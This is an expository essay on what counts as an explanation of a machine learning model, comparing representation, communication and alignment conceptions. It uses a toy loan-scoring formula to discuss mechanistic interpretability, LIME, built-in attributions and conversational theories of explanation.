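# What counts as an explanation of a machine learning model: representation, communication and alignment

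## The question and a loan decision to test it on

An explanation of a machine learning model is an account of why a program that learned its behaviour from data produces the outputs it does. Lenders, hospitals, employers and courts use such programs to help make decisions about people. The engineers who build a model want explanations to find its faults. A doctor or loan officer wants to know when to rely on the model. The decision subject, the person the decision is about, wants to know the reasons for the decision.

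The field that tries to meet these demands is called explainable AI, or XAI. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces the name to a project of DARPA, the US defence research agency, but the need is older. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, already had a substantial component for explaining itself. The field still has no agreed definition of "explanation". *XAI Handbook* (2021), an attempt at a common vocabulary, opens with the question of whether an explanation is an action, an outcome, a process or an object. Some researchers hold that an explanation must describe the model's inner workings correctly. Others see it as an exchange through which a person comes to understand, or as a way of reconciling the model's logic with human values.

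### What a trained model is, and why it is hard to read

A machine learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training runs the formula on many examples, measures how far each output is from the right answer, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. A neural network is a model made of many layers of small calculations. Each calculation multiplies its inputs by parameters (here usually called weights), adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer.

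Anyone with a copy of the model file can print every weight and check any single multiplication. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) gives two reasons why the model as a whole is still opaque, even to its builders. Networks can have up to a trillion parameters, so there are too many calculations to follow, and the calculations do not come with a meaning that people can easily understand. The lack of meaning is the harder problem, because spending more time on the calculations would not solve it. A weight of 0.37 in the nineteenth layer has no label such as "income", and its contribution depends on many other weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that engineers design the rules of training, "but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

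Some critics find this talk of mystery overblown. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), an analysis of 94 research papers, supports an objection by Guest and colleagues that whoever designs and builds such a model thereby knows its mechanism. The builders do know the architecture, meaning the number of layers, what each unit computes and how training adjusts the model's numbers. But that knowledge doesn't settle what the adjusted numbers do together, which is usually what someone asking about a particular output wants to know.

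### A refused loan

A model small enough to read at a glance makes the disagreement easier to see. Suppose that a lender has fitted the following formula to its records of past loans:

score = 20 + income − 15m − 10mr

Income is in thousands, m is the number of missed payments, and r is 1 for tenants and 0 for owners. The lender approves any score of at least 48. An applicant with an income of 45, one missed payment and a rented home scores 20 + 45 − 15 − 10 = 40, and the lender refuses the loan.

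The last term needs a second look. It vanishes for owners, and it vanishes for tenants who have never missed a payment. Renting therefore costs nothing by itself, but a missed payment costs an owner 15 points and a tenant 25. Changing one fact at a time gives these results:

| Change to the applicant's facts | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | Refusal |
| Income of 53 instead of 45 | 48 | Approval |
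| No missed payment | 65 | Approval |
| Owner instead of tenant | 50 | Approval |

This model is fully transparent, so a reader can check any proposed explanation against how the model works, which is difficult with a large network. People can still disagree about what would explain the refusal, so part of the dispute over explanation is unrelated to the size of the models.

### What "why did it decide that?" can ask

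Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum. The person who receives the explanation is the explainee. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025) notes that the two parties adapt the explanandum as they talk. Our applicant might start with "why did you refuse me?" and arrive at "why does it matter that I rent?" Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, separates two kinds of explanation by explainee. Explainability is explanation for ordinary people, such as a patient with a diagnosis, while interpretability in the narrow sense is explanation for theorists and is often quite technical. Many other writers use the two words interchangeably.

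Even with one explainee and one refusal, the question can be ambiguous. According to Buijsman, philosophers widely agree that explanations answer contrastive questions, such as "why this rather than that?" Buijsman borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, whose three-year-old son threw his food on the floor and explained that he was full. Being full may explain why the boy threw the food rather than eating it, but Lipton wanted to know why he threw it rather than leaving it on the plate.

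The same loan refusal can likewise have two correct explanations, depending on which approved applicant the refused one is compared with. Suppose the refused applicant rents and has missed one payment. If the applicant asks why the lender approved a neighbour who has the same income and also missed one payment but owns a house, the answer is that the applicant rents. If the applicant asks about a colleague who earns the same and also rents but has never missed a payment, the answer is the missed payment.

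It can also be unclear whether a "why" question is about the model or the world. Martens and colleagues point out that "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy" are different questions, and that even data scientists with experience in causal inference have trouble keeping them apart. A model can predict well from proxies for the real causes. In the formula, a tenant loses 25 points for a missed payment, but that doesn't show that renting makes anyone less likely to repay. The applicant may instead be asking for a justification, an account of why the decision is right or acceptable, rather than for either kind of cause.

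### The main kinds of explanation

A local explanation concerns one output, such as this refusal. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour in general, and here the formula itself would be one. A statement can be accurate locally but not globally. For example, "Each missed payment subtracts 25 points" is true for this applicant and every other tenant, but false for owners.

Nobody can explain a large network just by handing over its formula, so researchers often turn to post hoc explanation, in which a separate method produces an account of the model after training. Martens and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that the remedy for one complex technical system is to add another. Two kinds of post hoc explanation come up often.

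A feature attribution gives one number per input for how much that input contributed to an output. The starting point here is a home-owner with no income and no missed payments, who scores 20. Our applicant's income adds 45 points, and the missed payment takes away 15. The combination of missing a payment and renting takes away another 10, which must be assigned to individual inputs. All 10 points can go to the missed payment (−25 for the missed payment and 0 for renting), all to renting (−15 and −10), or half to each (−20 and −5). The total is 40 in every case. Shapley values, which come from game theory, are one rule for dividing such points.

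A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the output to change. The table above contains three, all true, and someone has to choose among them. Martens and colleagues describe how that choice can go wrong. In their example, a bank tells an applicant to earn more, stay longer in a job and borrow less, but withholds the fact that being male would have been enough. Our lender could likewise advise the applicant to earn 8,000 more without mentioning the tenancy. Buijsman notes that a counterfactual correctly identifies a change that would alter the output, but only for a single case, whereas on one leading philosophical account a good explanation contains a general rule for how outputs change with inputs. For example, "With an income of 53 you would have passed" doesn't tell the applicant how another missed payment would affect the result.

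### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model actually does, and plausible to the degree that it seems right to people, whether or not it is faithful. In a credit-scoring example from Martens and colleagues, an explanation cites "employment stability" when the model does not use it. An applicant who has just changed jobs might well find that convincing. The formula above would be perfectly faithful if printed on a refusal letter, but many recipients would learn nothing from it.

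*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which works with software that detects fake reviews, treats both failures as predictable. Researchers who focus only on the model produce faithful explanations that no one can use, and those who focus only on the reader produce friendly stories with a weak connection to what the model did. The paper also argues that faithfulness can do harm when it gives people a false sense of understanding. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) adds that an explanation can be meaningful to a user and still misdescribe the model, get the facts wrong, or fail by the standards of the field concerned. These tests are separate, so "The score fell by 25 because tenants who miss a payment rarely repay" can describe the model's arithmetic correctly and still be wrong about tenants.

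### Three conceptions and what each would license

An explanation's licence is what it entitles someone to do, such as repair a model, rely on its output, or demand that the lender change a decision. *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (2021) makes a related point, that people want many different types of explanation from a field that has tended to treat them as one. Martens and colleagues list five purposes of explaining: to win acceptance for a system, justify single decisions, expose faulty reasoning, improve models, and help everyone involved learn over time. But an explanation can serve a purpose without giving a licence. The invented story about employment stability might be very effective at winning acceptance for a system, but it would not entitle anyone to accept that system.

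On the **representation conception**, an explanation is a correct description of how the model produces its outputs. For the applicant, it would describe the calculation that led from their details to a score of 40. Such an explanation is meant to let people predict what the model will do with other inputs, find its faults and repair them.

The aim here is faithfulness, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined. (Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network by finding the internal parts and steps that cause its behaviour.) Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026), who criticise this conception in *Emergent, not Immanent*, identify three assumptions behind it: that what is being explained exists within the model, that people can discover at least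 some of it, and that their tools and their own presence have a negligible effect on it. All three seem harmless for a formula with four terms, but it is much less clear whether they hold for a large network.

The **communication conception** treats an explanation as an exchange that succeeds when a particular person comes to understand. For the loan decision, the question would be "what does this applicant need to hear, and ask, to understand why the lender said no?" The applicant can then claim that this understanding justifies decisions about how far to rely on the output and what to do before applying again. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) makes the related criticism that existing methods pursue accurate representation, while decision-makers need something plausible and useful enough to guide action.

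On the **alignment conception**, an explanation relates the model's logic to human values and reasons, so that either can be challenged and revised. The applicant's question becomes "Is it acceptable to count a missed payment more heavily against me because I rent?" Such an explanation licenses contestation, which means challenging a decision on grounds that should lead the decision-maker to change it. The lender might have to drop the last term of the formula, or might give a reason for it that changes the applicant's mind. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) is close to this conception, since it makes social and ethical values relevant to evaluating explanations.

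The three labels are only a way of sorting views, and few authors use all of them. The nearest precedent is a paper in the philosophy of science, *Dimensions of explanation* (Hochstein, 2023), which sets out a communicative concept of explanation (making something intelligible to an audience), a representational one (a theory or model that gives insight into the phenomenon) and an ontic one (the causes in the world that produce it). In the ontic sense, the missed payment and the tenancy explain the refusal even if nobody ever discovers that they caused it. The representation conception draws on both the representational and ontic concepts, since it requires a description that picks out what really produces the output. None of Hochstein's concepts corresponds to the alignment conception, and Hochstein treats the three as dimensions of every scientific explanation, not as rivals.

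### Other uses of "representation" and "alignment"

"Representation" already has another meaning in machine learning. The representation conception is about descriptions that people make of a model, whereas the "representations" inside a network are parts of the model itself. Chalmers reserves the word for internal entities that stand for something in the world, such as a pattern of activity that represents Paris, and observes that AI researchers often use it for any internal pattern. *The Concept of Representation in ML* warns against sliding from this engineering usage into claims about mental representation. An explanation may describe a network's internal representations, but an explanation of the loan formula can be completely correct even though the formula has no internal patterns to describe.

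"Alignment" is more confusing because it has two meanings. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) uses it for a technical property: the model itself computes the feature attributions and derives its output from them by a simple function. This is a strict requirement on how the model works, so it falls under the representation conception. AI alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) criticizes the usual description, acting in accordance with human intentions or values, for not specifying whose values count. The difference matters in the loan decision. If the lender wants to penalize tenants more for a missed payment, the formula does exactly what its owner intends, but the applicant may still have good grounds for objecting to it.

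## Arguments that an explanation must match the model's inner workings

The representation conception takes its standards from the philosophy of science. In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that to explain an event is to deduce it from a law. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe the requirement in *Evaluating Explanations*, an explanation is a valid argument from true premises, at least one of which is a general law. A statement that is true only by coincidence, such as "every member of this school board is bald," doesn't count as a law, whereas "gases expand when heated at constant pressure" does.

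The refused loan fits this model easily. Under the lender's formula, every tenant who has missed one payment and earns less than 53,000 is refused. Our applicant is such a tenant, so the refusal follows. This generalization is a law rather than a coincidence, because it follows from the formula and covers people who have not applied yet.

The deduction leaves out how the model gets to the refusal. Suppose two programmers each turn the formula into code, and each program scores our applicant:

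| Step | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add 20 and the income: 65 | Add 20 and the income: 65 |
| 2 | Subtract 15 per missed payment: 50 | Check tenancy, and set the penalty per missed payment at 25 for tenants or 15 for owners |
| 3 | If the applicant rents, subtract another 10 per missed payment: 40 | Subtract the penalty: 40 |

The programs give every possible applicant the same score, so the same laws about inputs and outputs hold for both. But the running total of 50 occurs only in Program A, and the same repair can affect the programs' scores differently. If an engineer changes the 15 to 12, Program A gives our applicant 43, while Program B still gives 40 because its 15 applies only to owners. To predict the effect of the change, the engineer has to know which program the lender runs.

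### From laws to mechanisms

Later philosophers of science tried to identify what deduction from laws was missing. Wesley Salmon and colleagues proposed in 1971 that X helps explain Y if X changes the probability of Y, or P(Y|X) ≠ P(Y). Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a counterexample. Ice cream sells better on days with shark attacks, but the attacks don't explain the sales, since hot weather may cause both. By 1984 Salmon was defending an "ontic" view, on which explanations consist of real things in the world. On this view, the steps that produced the score of 40 are the explanation of the refusal, and a letter to the applicant only describes them.

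Philosophers known as the new mechanists turned this into a method. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) draws on their definition from 2000, by Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver. They define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they lead from a starting condition to a finishing one. We can explain a heated metal rod's expansion by citing the law that all metals expand when heated, or by describing the mechanism, in which the atoms vibrate harder, increasing the average distance between them and so lengthening the rod.

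To find a mechanism, researchers break what the system does into smaller tasks (decomposition) and assign each task to a part of the system that performs it (localisation). They may then build a model from what they found and check whether it behaves like the original (recomposition). Each part may contain a mechanism of its own, and researchers in every science stop at the level where the parts no longer puzzle them. For example, a biologist can explain how a heart pumps without using particle physics.

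### Taking a network apart

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should study large neural networks as biologists study organisms, because training gives the networks a structure that their programmers did not specify. They contrast this with a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, which picks a separate explanation method for each situation. A feature attribution may answer one narrow question well, but many such answers together don't show how the model works as a whole.

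Kästner and Crook show that the method can work using a study of curve detection, and Rabiza uses the same study. Cammarata, Olah and colleagues at OpenAI studied how InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, detects curves. For each neuron (a single unit of a layer) in the first five layers, they generated an image that made the neuron respond as strongly as possible. They sorted the neurons into families by what these images showed, such as lines, curves or colour contrasts. Then they traced the connections from the curve neurons back towards the input and found that simple edge filters fed detectors of short line segments, which fed detectors of lines and slight curves, which fed the curve detectors.

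The team also tested the rival idea that the neurons recognised particular curved objects. Artificial curves with different fills and colours produced the same responses, which counted against that idea. Finally, one of the researchers set the weights of a blank network by hand, following the team's account of the circuit, and the hand-made detectors responded to test images much as the trained ones did. The circuit has more than 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences can describe what it does.

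Kästner and Crook regard the hand-made network as a severe test, meaning one that a false account of the circuit would probably have failed. It is strong evidence but not sufficient by itself, as the two loan programs show. Program B would pass as a reconstruction of Program A if the only test were to compare outputs. The hand-made network shows that the described steps are enough to detect curves. The claim that InceptionV1 takes those steps also rests on the connections the team traced inside it.

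It is less clear how far the method extends. Rabiza points out that the study explained a family of ten neurons in a network with 22 layers and between 5 and 6 million parameters, while the language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. Kästner and Crook answer that researchers look for patterns, which can recur many times in a network, and need not examine every parameter. They also list advantages over brain science: researchers know all of a network's weights and can perform any experiment on it. Rabiza is more cautious, warning that in some networks each part's behaviour may depend so heavily on many other parts that taking the network apart explains little, and that complete knowledge of a large network's mechanism may be out of reach in practice. Kästner and Crook think researchers can find out how far a given network can be divided into parts only by trying. Later work on language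 models has at least found better parts than neurons, namely patterns of activity spread across many neurons.

### Four conditions and an ideal explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn the mechanists' ideas into a definition. An explanation belongs to mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four conditions:

- It is **model-level**: it concerns the network itself and not the software around it. A language model only gives probabilities for the next piece of text. Other software picks one, and may also run searches or call further models.
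- It is **ontic**: it refers to things that really exist in the model. "The aether pushed the bottle and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" has steps but fails this condition, because there is no aether.
- It is **causal-mechanistic**: it follows the process from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" names something real but gives no steps.
- It is **falsifiable**: it makes predictions that a test could show to be wrong.

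The ontic condition is hard to check in a network because its internal parts are not labelled. Suppose a researcher claims that some pattern of activity in a large credit model stands for tenancy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests for such claims from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. First, the pattern must carry information about whether the applicant rents. Second, the model must use that information, so that removing it makes the model worse at its task. Third, the pattern must be able to misrepresent the applicant. If the researcher copies it from a run on a tenant's application into a run on an owner's, the model should tend to treat the owner as a tenant.

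On their account, all this research aims to find the model's "ur-explanation" (the German prefix "ur-" indicates an origin), which they define as the idealised explanation of the model's behaviour on some range of inputs, in terms of the structures the model has learned. This differs from the complete record of a calculation, which is always available and even amounts to a formal proof that this input gives this output, but is far too long to enlighten anyone. A good explanation compresses the record by finding the regularities in it.

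They therefore distinguish two senses of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if it matches the ur-explanation, which they spell out layer by layer. Let xᵢ be the model's activity at layer i, and let sᵢ be the activity the explanation gives for that layer. The explanation is explanatorily faithful, over a given range of inputs, to the extent that sᵢ closely matches xᵢ at every layer. Program B is a behaviourally perfect explanation of Program A, but it is explanatorily unfaithful because nothing in it corresponds to the running total of 50.

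Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that it is difficult to define how "closely" an explanation must match a model. They hold that people can only interpret a network at a chosen level of precision, and by a chosen measure of it. Someone who wants to guarantee that a system is safe needs a closer match than someone who wants to nudge its behaviour. The definition therefore depends partly on the purposes of the person asking, although it seemed to depend only on the model.

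Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that there is an ur-explanation to find because of Hilary Putnam's argument that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if they were badly wrong. They use the argument twice. A network that predicts new data well has probably captured real structure in the world, and an explanation that correctly predicts the network's activity at each layer has probably captured the structure of the network. The first step is weaker, because a credit model can predict repayment well from proxies, and then its parts need not correspond to anything that makes people repay. The second step does not depend on the first, because researchers can check a claim about a layer against that layer's activity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, a much stronger claim that mathematical results cast doubt on.

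A correct explanation might still be beyond human understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept "alien" if a model relies on it and no explanation could make it intelligible to people. Mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if such concepts are rare or unimportant, a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form says that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence whose explanatory knowledge is within some class of complexity. The weak form says "most" instead of "everything". They do not define the class or argue for either form, but they say that a good argument against the weak form should make researchers reconsider the field. Kästner and Crook are more hopeful, because scientists often invent concepts for unfamiliar things. The OpenAI team, for example, borrowed the idea of a recurring "motif" from systems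 biology. This history supports the weak form better than the strong one, since biologists have described living things usefully without understanding everything important about them.

### Attributions built into the model

Another way to get a faithful explanation is to design the model around it, as *Aligned explanations in neural networks* proposes for feature attributions. Alignment in the paper's sense requires that the model compute its output from the attributions and that the attributions apply to features people can interpret. The paper's motivating example is a network that detects cancer from irrelevant marks on a scan while a separate explanation method highlights plausible tissue, so a doctor could trust the result for the wrong reason.

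The proposed networks, called PiNets, look at each input twice. On the first look, the network works out a coefficient for every feature. On the second, it multiplies each feature by its coefficient and adds up the results. The loan formula can take the same form:

score = 20 + 1 × income + (−15 − 10r) × m

For our applicant the coefficient of m is −25, so the missed payment contributes −25 points. This coefficient already includes the 10 points that depend on both the missed payment and the tenancy, so nobody has to decide afterwards how to divide them. A designer who had included tenancy as a third feature could have built a model that gives the same score but assigns −15 to the missed payment and −10 to renting, and each attribution would be correct for its own model.

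The applicant would still not learn from "−25 for the missed payment" that an owner loses only 15. That difference comes from how the coefficient is calculated, and in a PiNet a neural network calculates it. The paper describes the design as moving the black box from the features to the coefficients.

In one experiment, the researchers trained several PiNets on artificial images of shapes, where they knew which pixels mattered. A variant with a poorly suited second stage classified the images very accurately, but its attributions found the relevant pixels at a rate close to chance. It computed the answer early on and then passed it along through the coefficients. The final sum came from the attributions, but they revealed almost nothing about how the network had recognised the shape. With a better second stage, the attributions did pick out the shapes. The paper therefore treats alignment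 as only one of four tests. The other three are whether an attribution picks out relevant signals, stays stable when the context changes and contains enough information to recover the prediction.

### The one question that current algorithms answer

Most explanation methods meet neither of these standards, and Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, ask what they do achieve. They imagine Alice, a curious user whose spam filter has just marked an email as spam, and list seven questions she might reasonably ask. By elimination, they argue that current algorithms answer only one:

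| Alice's question | Renftle and colleagues' verdict |
|---|---|
| 1. Why did the filter classify this email as spam? | Unanswered: it requires knowing how the filter was made |
| 2. How does the filter distinguish spam from other email? | Answered, after some rewording |
| 3. What distinguishes spam from other email in the training data? | Answered at most in part, as a by-product of question 2 |
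| 4. How does the filter work? | Unanswered: it requires a description of the training procedure |
| 5. Does it work like my old filter? | Trivial: two complex models hardly ever work the same way |
| 6. Why does it disagree with me? | Trivial: its method is bound to differ from hers |
| 7. What distinguishes spam from normal email in general? | Unanswered: it concerns the world and not the model |

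The second question can be restated as how to represent a model "as a simple function that uses interpreted attributes". An interpreted attribute is one that people can understand and talk about, such as the sender's domain. This involves two separate tasks. Approximation uses a simpler "surrogate" model to imitate the complex one, usually with some loss of accuracy. Translation converts the quantities a model computes with into terms that people use. It can be easy, as when a filter's only input records whether the email contains the word "money", or impossible, if no human term corresponds to what the model computes. Renftle and colleagues find many methods for approximation and fewer for translation, and they find that tasks needing both remain an open problem.

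Their verdict on the first question is debatable because it assumes that explaining a classification means explaining how the model came about. Anyone who has the loan formula can say why the applicant scored 40 without knowing how the lender fitted it. But their main finding matters for the representation conception. Researchers measure a surrogate's quality by its behavioural faithfulness, which is how well it predicts the complex model's outputs. By that measure, Program B is a perfect surrogate for Program A.

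### Rationalisations or idealisations

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is harsher about post hoc methods, which she wrote in 2019 "do not provide enough detail to understand what the black box is doing" (quoted by Kästner and Crook). The objection is that a post hoc explanation usually computes something quite different from the model and sometimes gives different results. Critics infer that it is a rationalisation, a convincing story about a decision that the model reached in some other way. Rudin prefers models that people can understand directly, at least where they are about as accurate as black boxes.

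LIME, a widely used method, shows what the critics have in mind. It makes many slightly altered copies of an input, runs the model on all of them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with most attention to the copies closest to the original. Suppose such a method produced this stand-in for the loan formula, for applicants with the same income as ours:

score = 75 − 25m − 10r

The stand-in gives the right score for our applicant (40), and would also do so if the applicant had not missed a payment (65) or owned a home (50). But it gives 75 for an owner with no missed payment, when the true score is 65. This is because the stand-in subtracts 10 points from every tenant, while the real formula subtracts them only from tenants who have missed a payment.

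The philosopher Will Fleisher, who like Andrés Páez starts from understanding rather than explanation, replies that science uses many models like this. Physicists learn a great deal about real gases from a model in which molecules take up no space. Such idealisations misrepresent their subject, sometimes on purpose, and help people understand it better. LIME likewise builds a model of a model. Fleisher concludes that an explanation can give adequate understanding without being perfectly accurate or computing what the original computes. This view has some practical support, since Kästner and Crook credit LIME with helping people judge which of two classifiers is better.

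The reply refutes the claim that a false explanation can't explain at all, but it helps the applicant less. Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas model breaks down, while an applicant who receives the stand-in doesn't know when it does. They could safely use it to work out the effect of one change, but they would wrongly believe that renting lowers the score by 10 points even with a clean record. People are therefore entitled to rely on an idealisation only where someone has checked it against the model, and they need to be told where that is.

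### Whether the explanations are causal

An explanation that perfectly matches a model's inner workings might still not be causal. In 2026 Buijsman raised doubts about whether explanations of AI models are causal. Rabiza considers a related worry, that neural networks are not real mechanisms. Strict mechanists want an explanation to specify every causally relevant part, but a neural network is a piece of mathematics, and the computer that runs it usually has no physical component for each neuron. The loan formula has the same problem, because nothing in the equation happens before anything else. Only a program that runs on a machine has steps, which is why the same formula could be implemented as both Program A and Program B.

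Rabiza answers that an explanation of a network is a "mechanism sketch", which describes how the functional parts work together and deliberately leaves out the hardware. Rabiza also relies on a less demanding idea of causation, which Buijsman used in 2022, following the philosopher James Woodward. On this view, x causes y if an intervention on x changes y. The 15 in Program A is therefore a cause of the applicant's score, since editing it changes the score. An engineer mainly wants to know what an edit will do, and may not care much whether this is causation in a fuller sense.

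### What a matching explanation entitles people to do

Supporters first claim that an explanation that matches a model's inner workings lets people repair the model. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, call support for intervention a key virtue of mechanistic explanations, because they identify the parts responsible for a behaviour and so show how someone might change it. An engineer who wants to lower the penalty for owners alone can change the 15 in Program B, but the same edit in Program A would also lower it for tenants. The engineer couldn't learn this from an explanation that covers only outputs.

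A closely related argument is that knowing a model's inner workings justifies predictions about what it will do after a change, or in a situation nobody has tried. Kästner and Crook's example is CLIP, which matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Nothing in ordinary reliability tests had suggested this would happen. An attribution that highlighted the label would have shown what CLIP relied on, but not why the writing outweighed the fruit. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which let them explain the mistake and expect similar ones with other labels. The discovery started from odd behaviour, which fits Williams and colleagues' warning against treating the study of behaviour as inferior to the study of mechanisms. Edge cases and breakdowns show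 researchers what needs explaining and help them choose between hypotheses about the mechanism.

Supporters also argue that an explanation of a model's inner workings lets auditors judge whether the model is fit for use. Testing alone can't settle that for a large network, because it has too many possible inputs. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, any description of behaviour must either omit some inputs or group them together, and both are risky where a mistake would be serious. In the loan formula, an auditor can see from the term −10mr that the model treats tenants differently, and by how much, for every applicant. Kästner and Crook hope that expert knowledge of this kind will also support public trust, since people often trust a technology because they believe that someone understands it. Renftle and colleagues doubt that correct explanations lead to trust, because people may trust a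 system for its record or its maker's reputation, and a correct explanation may not convince them.

An audit of this kind covers only what the explanation covers. Kästner and Crook concede that knowing a model's mechanism will not reveal all the effects of using it in a particular social setting. The model-level condition limits the audit further. Suppose the lender's software rejected every applicant under 21 before the formula ran. An auditor could have a complete and faithful explanation of the formula and still not know why a 20-year-old was refused.

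## Arguments that explaining is a form of communication

Hempel and the philosophers who followed him wanted to know what explains events in the world. People also talk about explaining the meaning of a word, or explaining a decision, by which they often mean justifying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* points out that philosophers never meant the standard theories to cover these uses. The communication conception starts from the fact that someone who explains a decision, such as a lender who has refused a loan, is talking to somebody.

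### Questions, acts and conversations

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *Pragmatics of Explanation*, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question, which has three parts. The topic is the fact to be explained, here that the lender refused our applicant. The contrast class contains the topic and the alternatives the asker has in mind, such as the lender refusing the neighbour who owns a house. The relevance relation determines what sort of thing counts as an answer. An engineer who asks why the applicant scored 40 wants the steps of the calculation, while a regulator who asks the same thing may want the lender's reasons for including tenancy in the formula.

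Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen has no adequate way to limit what counts as relevant. An applicant who believes in astrology could ask for the positions of the planets on the day of the application, and a true report of them would then explain the refusal. For the loan formula, this is easy to prevent by admitting only facts that change the score, but that limit comes from the model, not from anything the two parties say to each other. Context may determine only which true answer is worth giving. *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) argues against the stronger view that context also determines whether a statement like "the lender refused you because you rent" is true.

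Achinstein (1986), in *The Nature of Explanation*, starts from the act of explaining and treats the explanation as its product. A speaker explains something by saying words meant to make it understandable, and the listener is supposed to come to know that the words are a correct answer. Someone who tells an applicant "You missed a payment" can be explaining a refusal or reproaching the applicant, depending on what they intend. The requirement of correctness seems too strict, because an expert who gives a child a simplified account of gravity seems to explain something even if the account is not quite true.

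If explaining is something people do in conversation, the rules of conversation should apply to it. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed four in 1975: say only what you believe to be true and have evidence for, say as much as the listener needs and no more, be relevant, and be clear. The psychologist Denis Hilton applied them to causal explanation, arguing that explaining always involves someone explaining something to someone. "We refused you because you applied" names a real cause of the refusal, but it breaks the second rule because the applicant already knows it. Hilton and Ben Slugoski also found that people tend to cite whatever is abnormal in the situation. If nearly all the lender's applicants rent, the natural thing to mention is the missed payment. If nearly all of them own their homes and many have missed a payment, the natural thing to mention is that the applicant rents, even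 though the arithmetic behind the refusal is the same.

### What people expect from an explanation

Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought this work to the attention of computer scientists. From a survey of more than 250 publications, Miller drew four findings:

- People ask why one thing happened rather than another.
- They expect one or two causes, selected from a great many, and hardly ever want the complete list.
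- They find causes more satisfying than probabilities. "Most tenants with a missed payment fail" would tell our applicant little without a reason for the pattern.
- Explanations are social. The explainer passes on knowledge in an interaction, and shapes it by what they think the other person believes.

Miller criticizes researchers in explainable AI for relying mostly on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is. The people who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge what would help someone who doesn't understand it.

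These findings describe what people do, and Miller acknowledges that people select causes in a biased way. The findings alone do not show that software should imitate people. Miller further argues that people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect the same kind of explanation from them. If so, designers know what users will find natural, but not whether that kind of explanation serves them best. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, similarly criticises pragmatic theories in general for tending to analyse how people use the word "explanation" without much concern for how they ought to use it.

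In Miller's account, one party still has the knowledge and the other receives it. A more demanding view treats explaining as a social practice in which the two parties build the explanation together, including the question it answers. The explainer watches for signs of understanding, compares them with what the explainee needs to grasp, and adjusts the help to fit. Psychologists call this adjustment scaffolding, a term from research on how adults help children with tasks slightly beyond them. The explainee steers the conversation through questions and puzzled looks. For example, if a program recommends an unusual combination of training courses to a job seeker, the job seeker may first want a justification, then learn something about careers in health services, and end up asking how to enrol, so nobody could have written the whole explanation in advance.

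An experiment by Herbert Clark and Meredyth Krych provides some evidence that this back-and-forth matters. Pairs who could not monitor each other made eight times as many errors as pairs who could, although their task was not to explain a decision. If the view is right, a refusal letter is at best the start of an explanation, however well the lender tailors it. The view also creates a risk, because if the parties settle the question as they go, a skilled explainer can move the applicant from "why does it matter that I rent?" to "how do I qualify next time?" The applicant may then leave satisfied without an answer to the original question.

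### Explanation as the repair of a mistaken expectation

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, turned part of this view into an algorithm for planning, where a program chooses a sequence of actions for a robot. Earlier programs mostly explained a plan in terms of their own model of the task, which Chakraborti and colleagues call a soliloquy. Their algorithm instead starts with two models, the robot's and the person's. A plan needs explaining when it is the best in the robot's model but not in the person's.

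The loan case has the same structure. Suppose our applicant believes that the formula is

score = 20 + income − 15m

and works out 20 + 45 − 15 = 50, which is above the threshold of 48. The applicant expects approval and gets a refusal. What explains the refusal is the missing term, −10mr: a missed payment counts for more if you rent. Once the applicant adds it, the score comes to 40 and the refusal is what they would have predicted. The lender has no need to mention the 20 points that everyone starts with or the weight on income, because the applicant already has those right.

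In the formal version, M<sub>R</sub> is the robot's model, M<sub>H</sub> is the person's, and π is the robot's plan. C(π, M) is the cost of the plan according to model M, and C*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. The plan puzzles the person when C(π, M<sub>H</sub>) > C*(M<sub>H</sub>), because they can think of a lower-cost one. A complete explanation is a set of edits that turns M<sub>H</sub> into a model M′ in which C(π, M′) = C*(M′). The algorithm searches for the smallest such set. Every edit must change part of the person's model to match the robot's, so the program cannot make something up to justify the plan.

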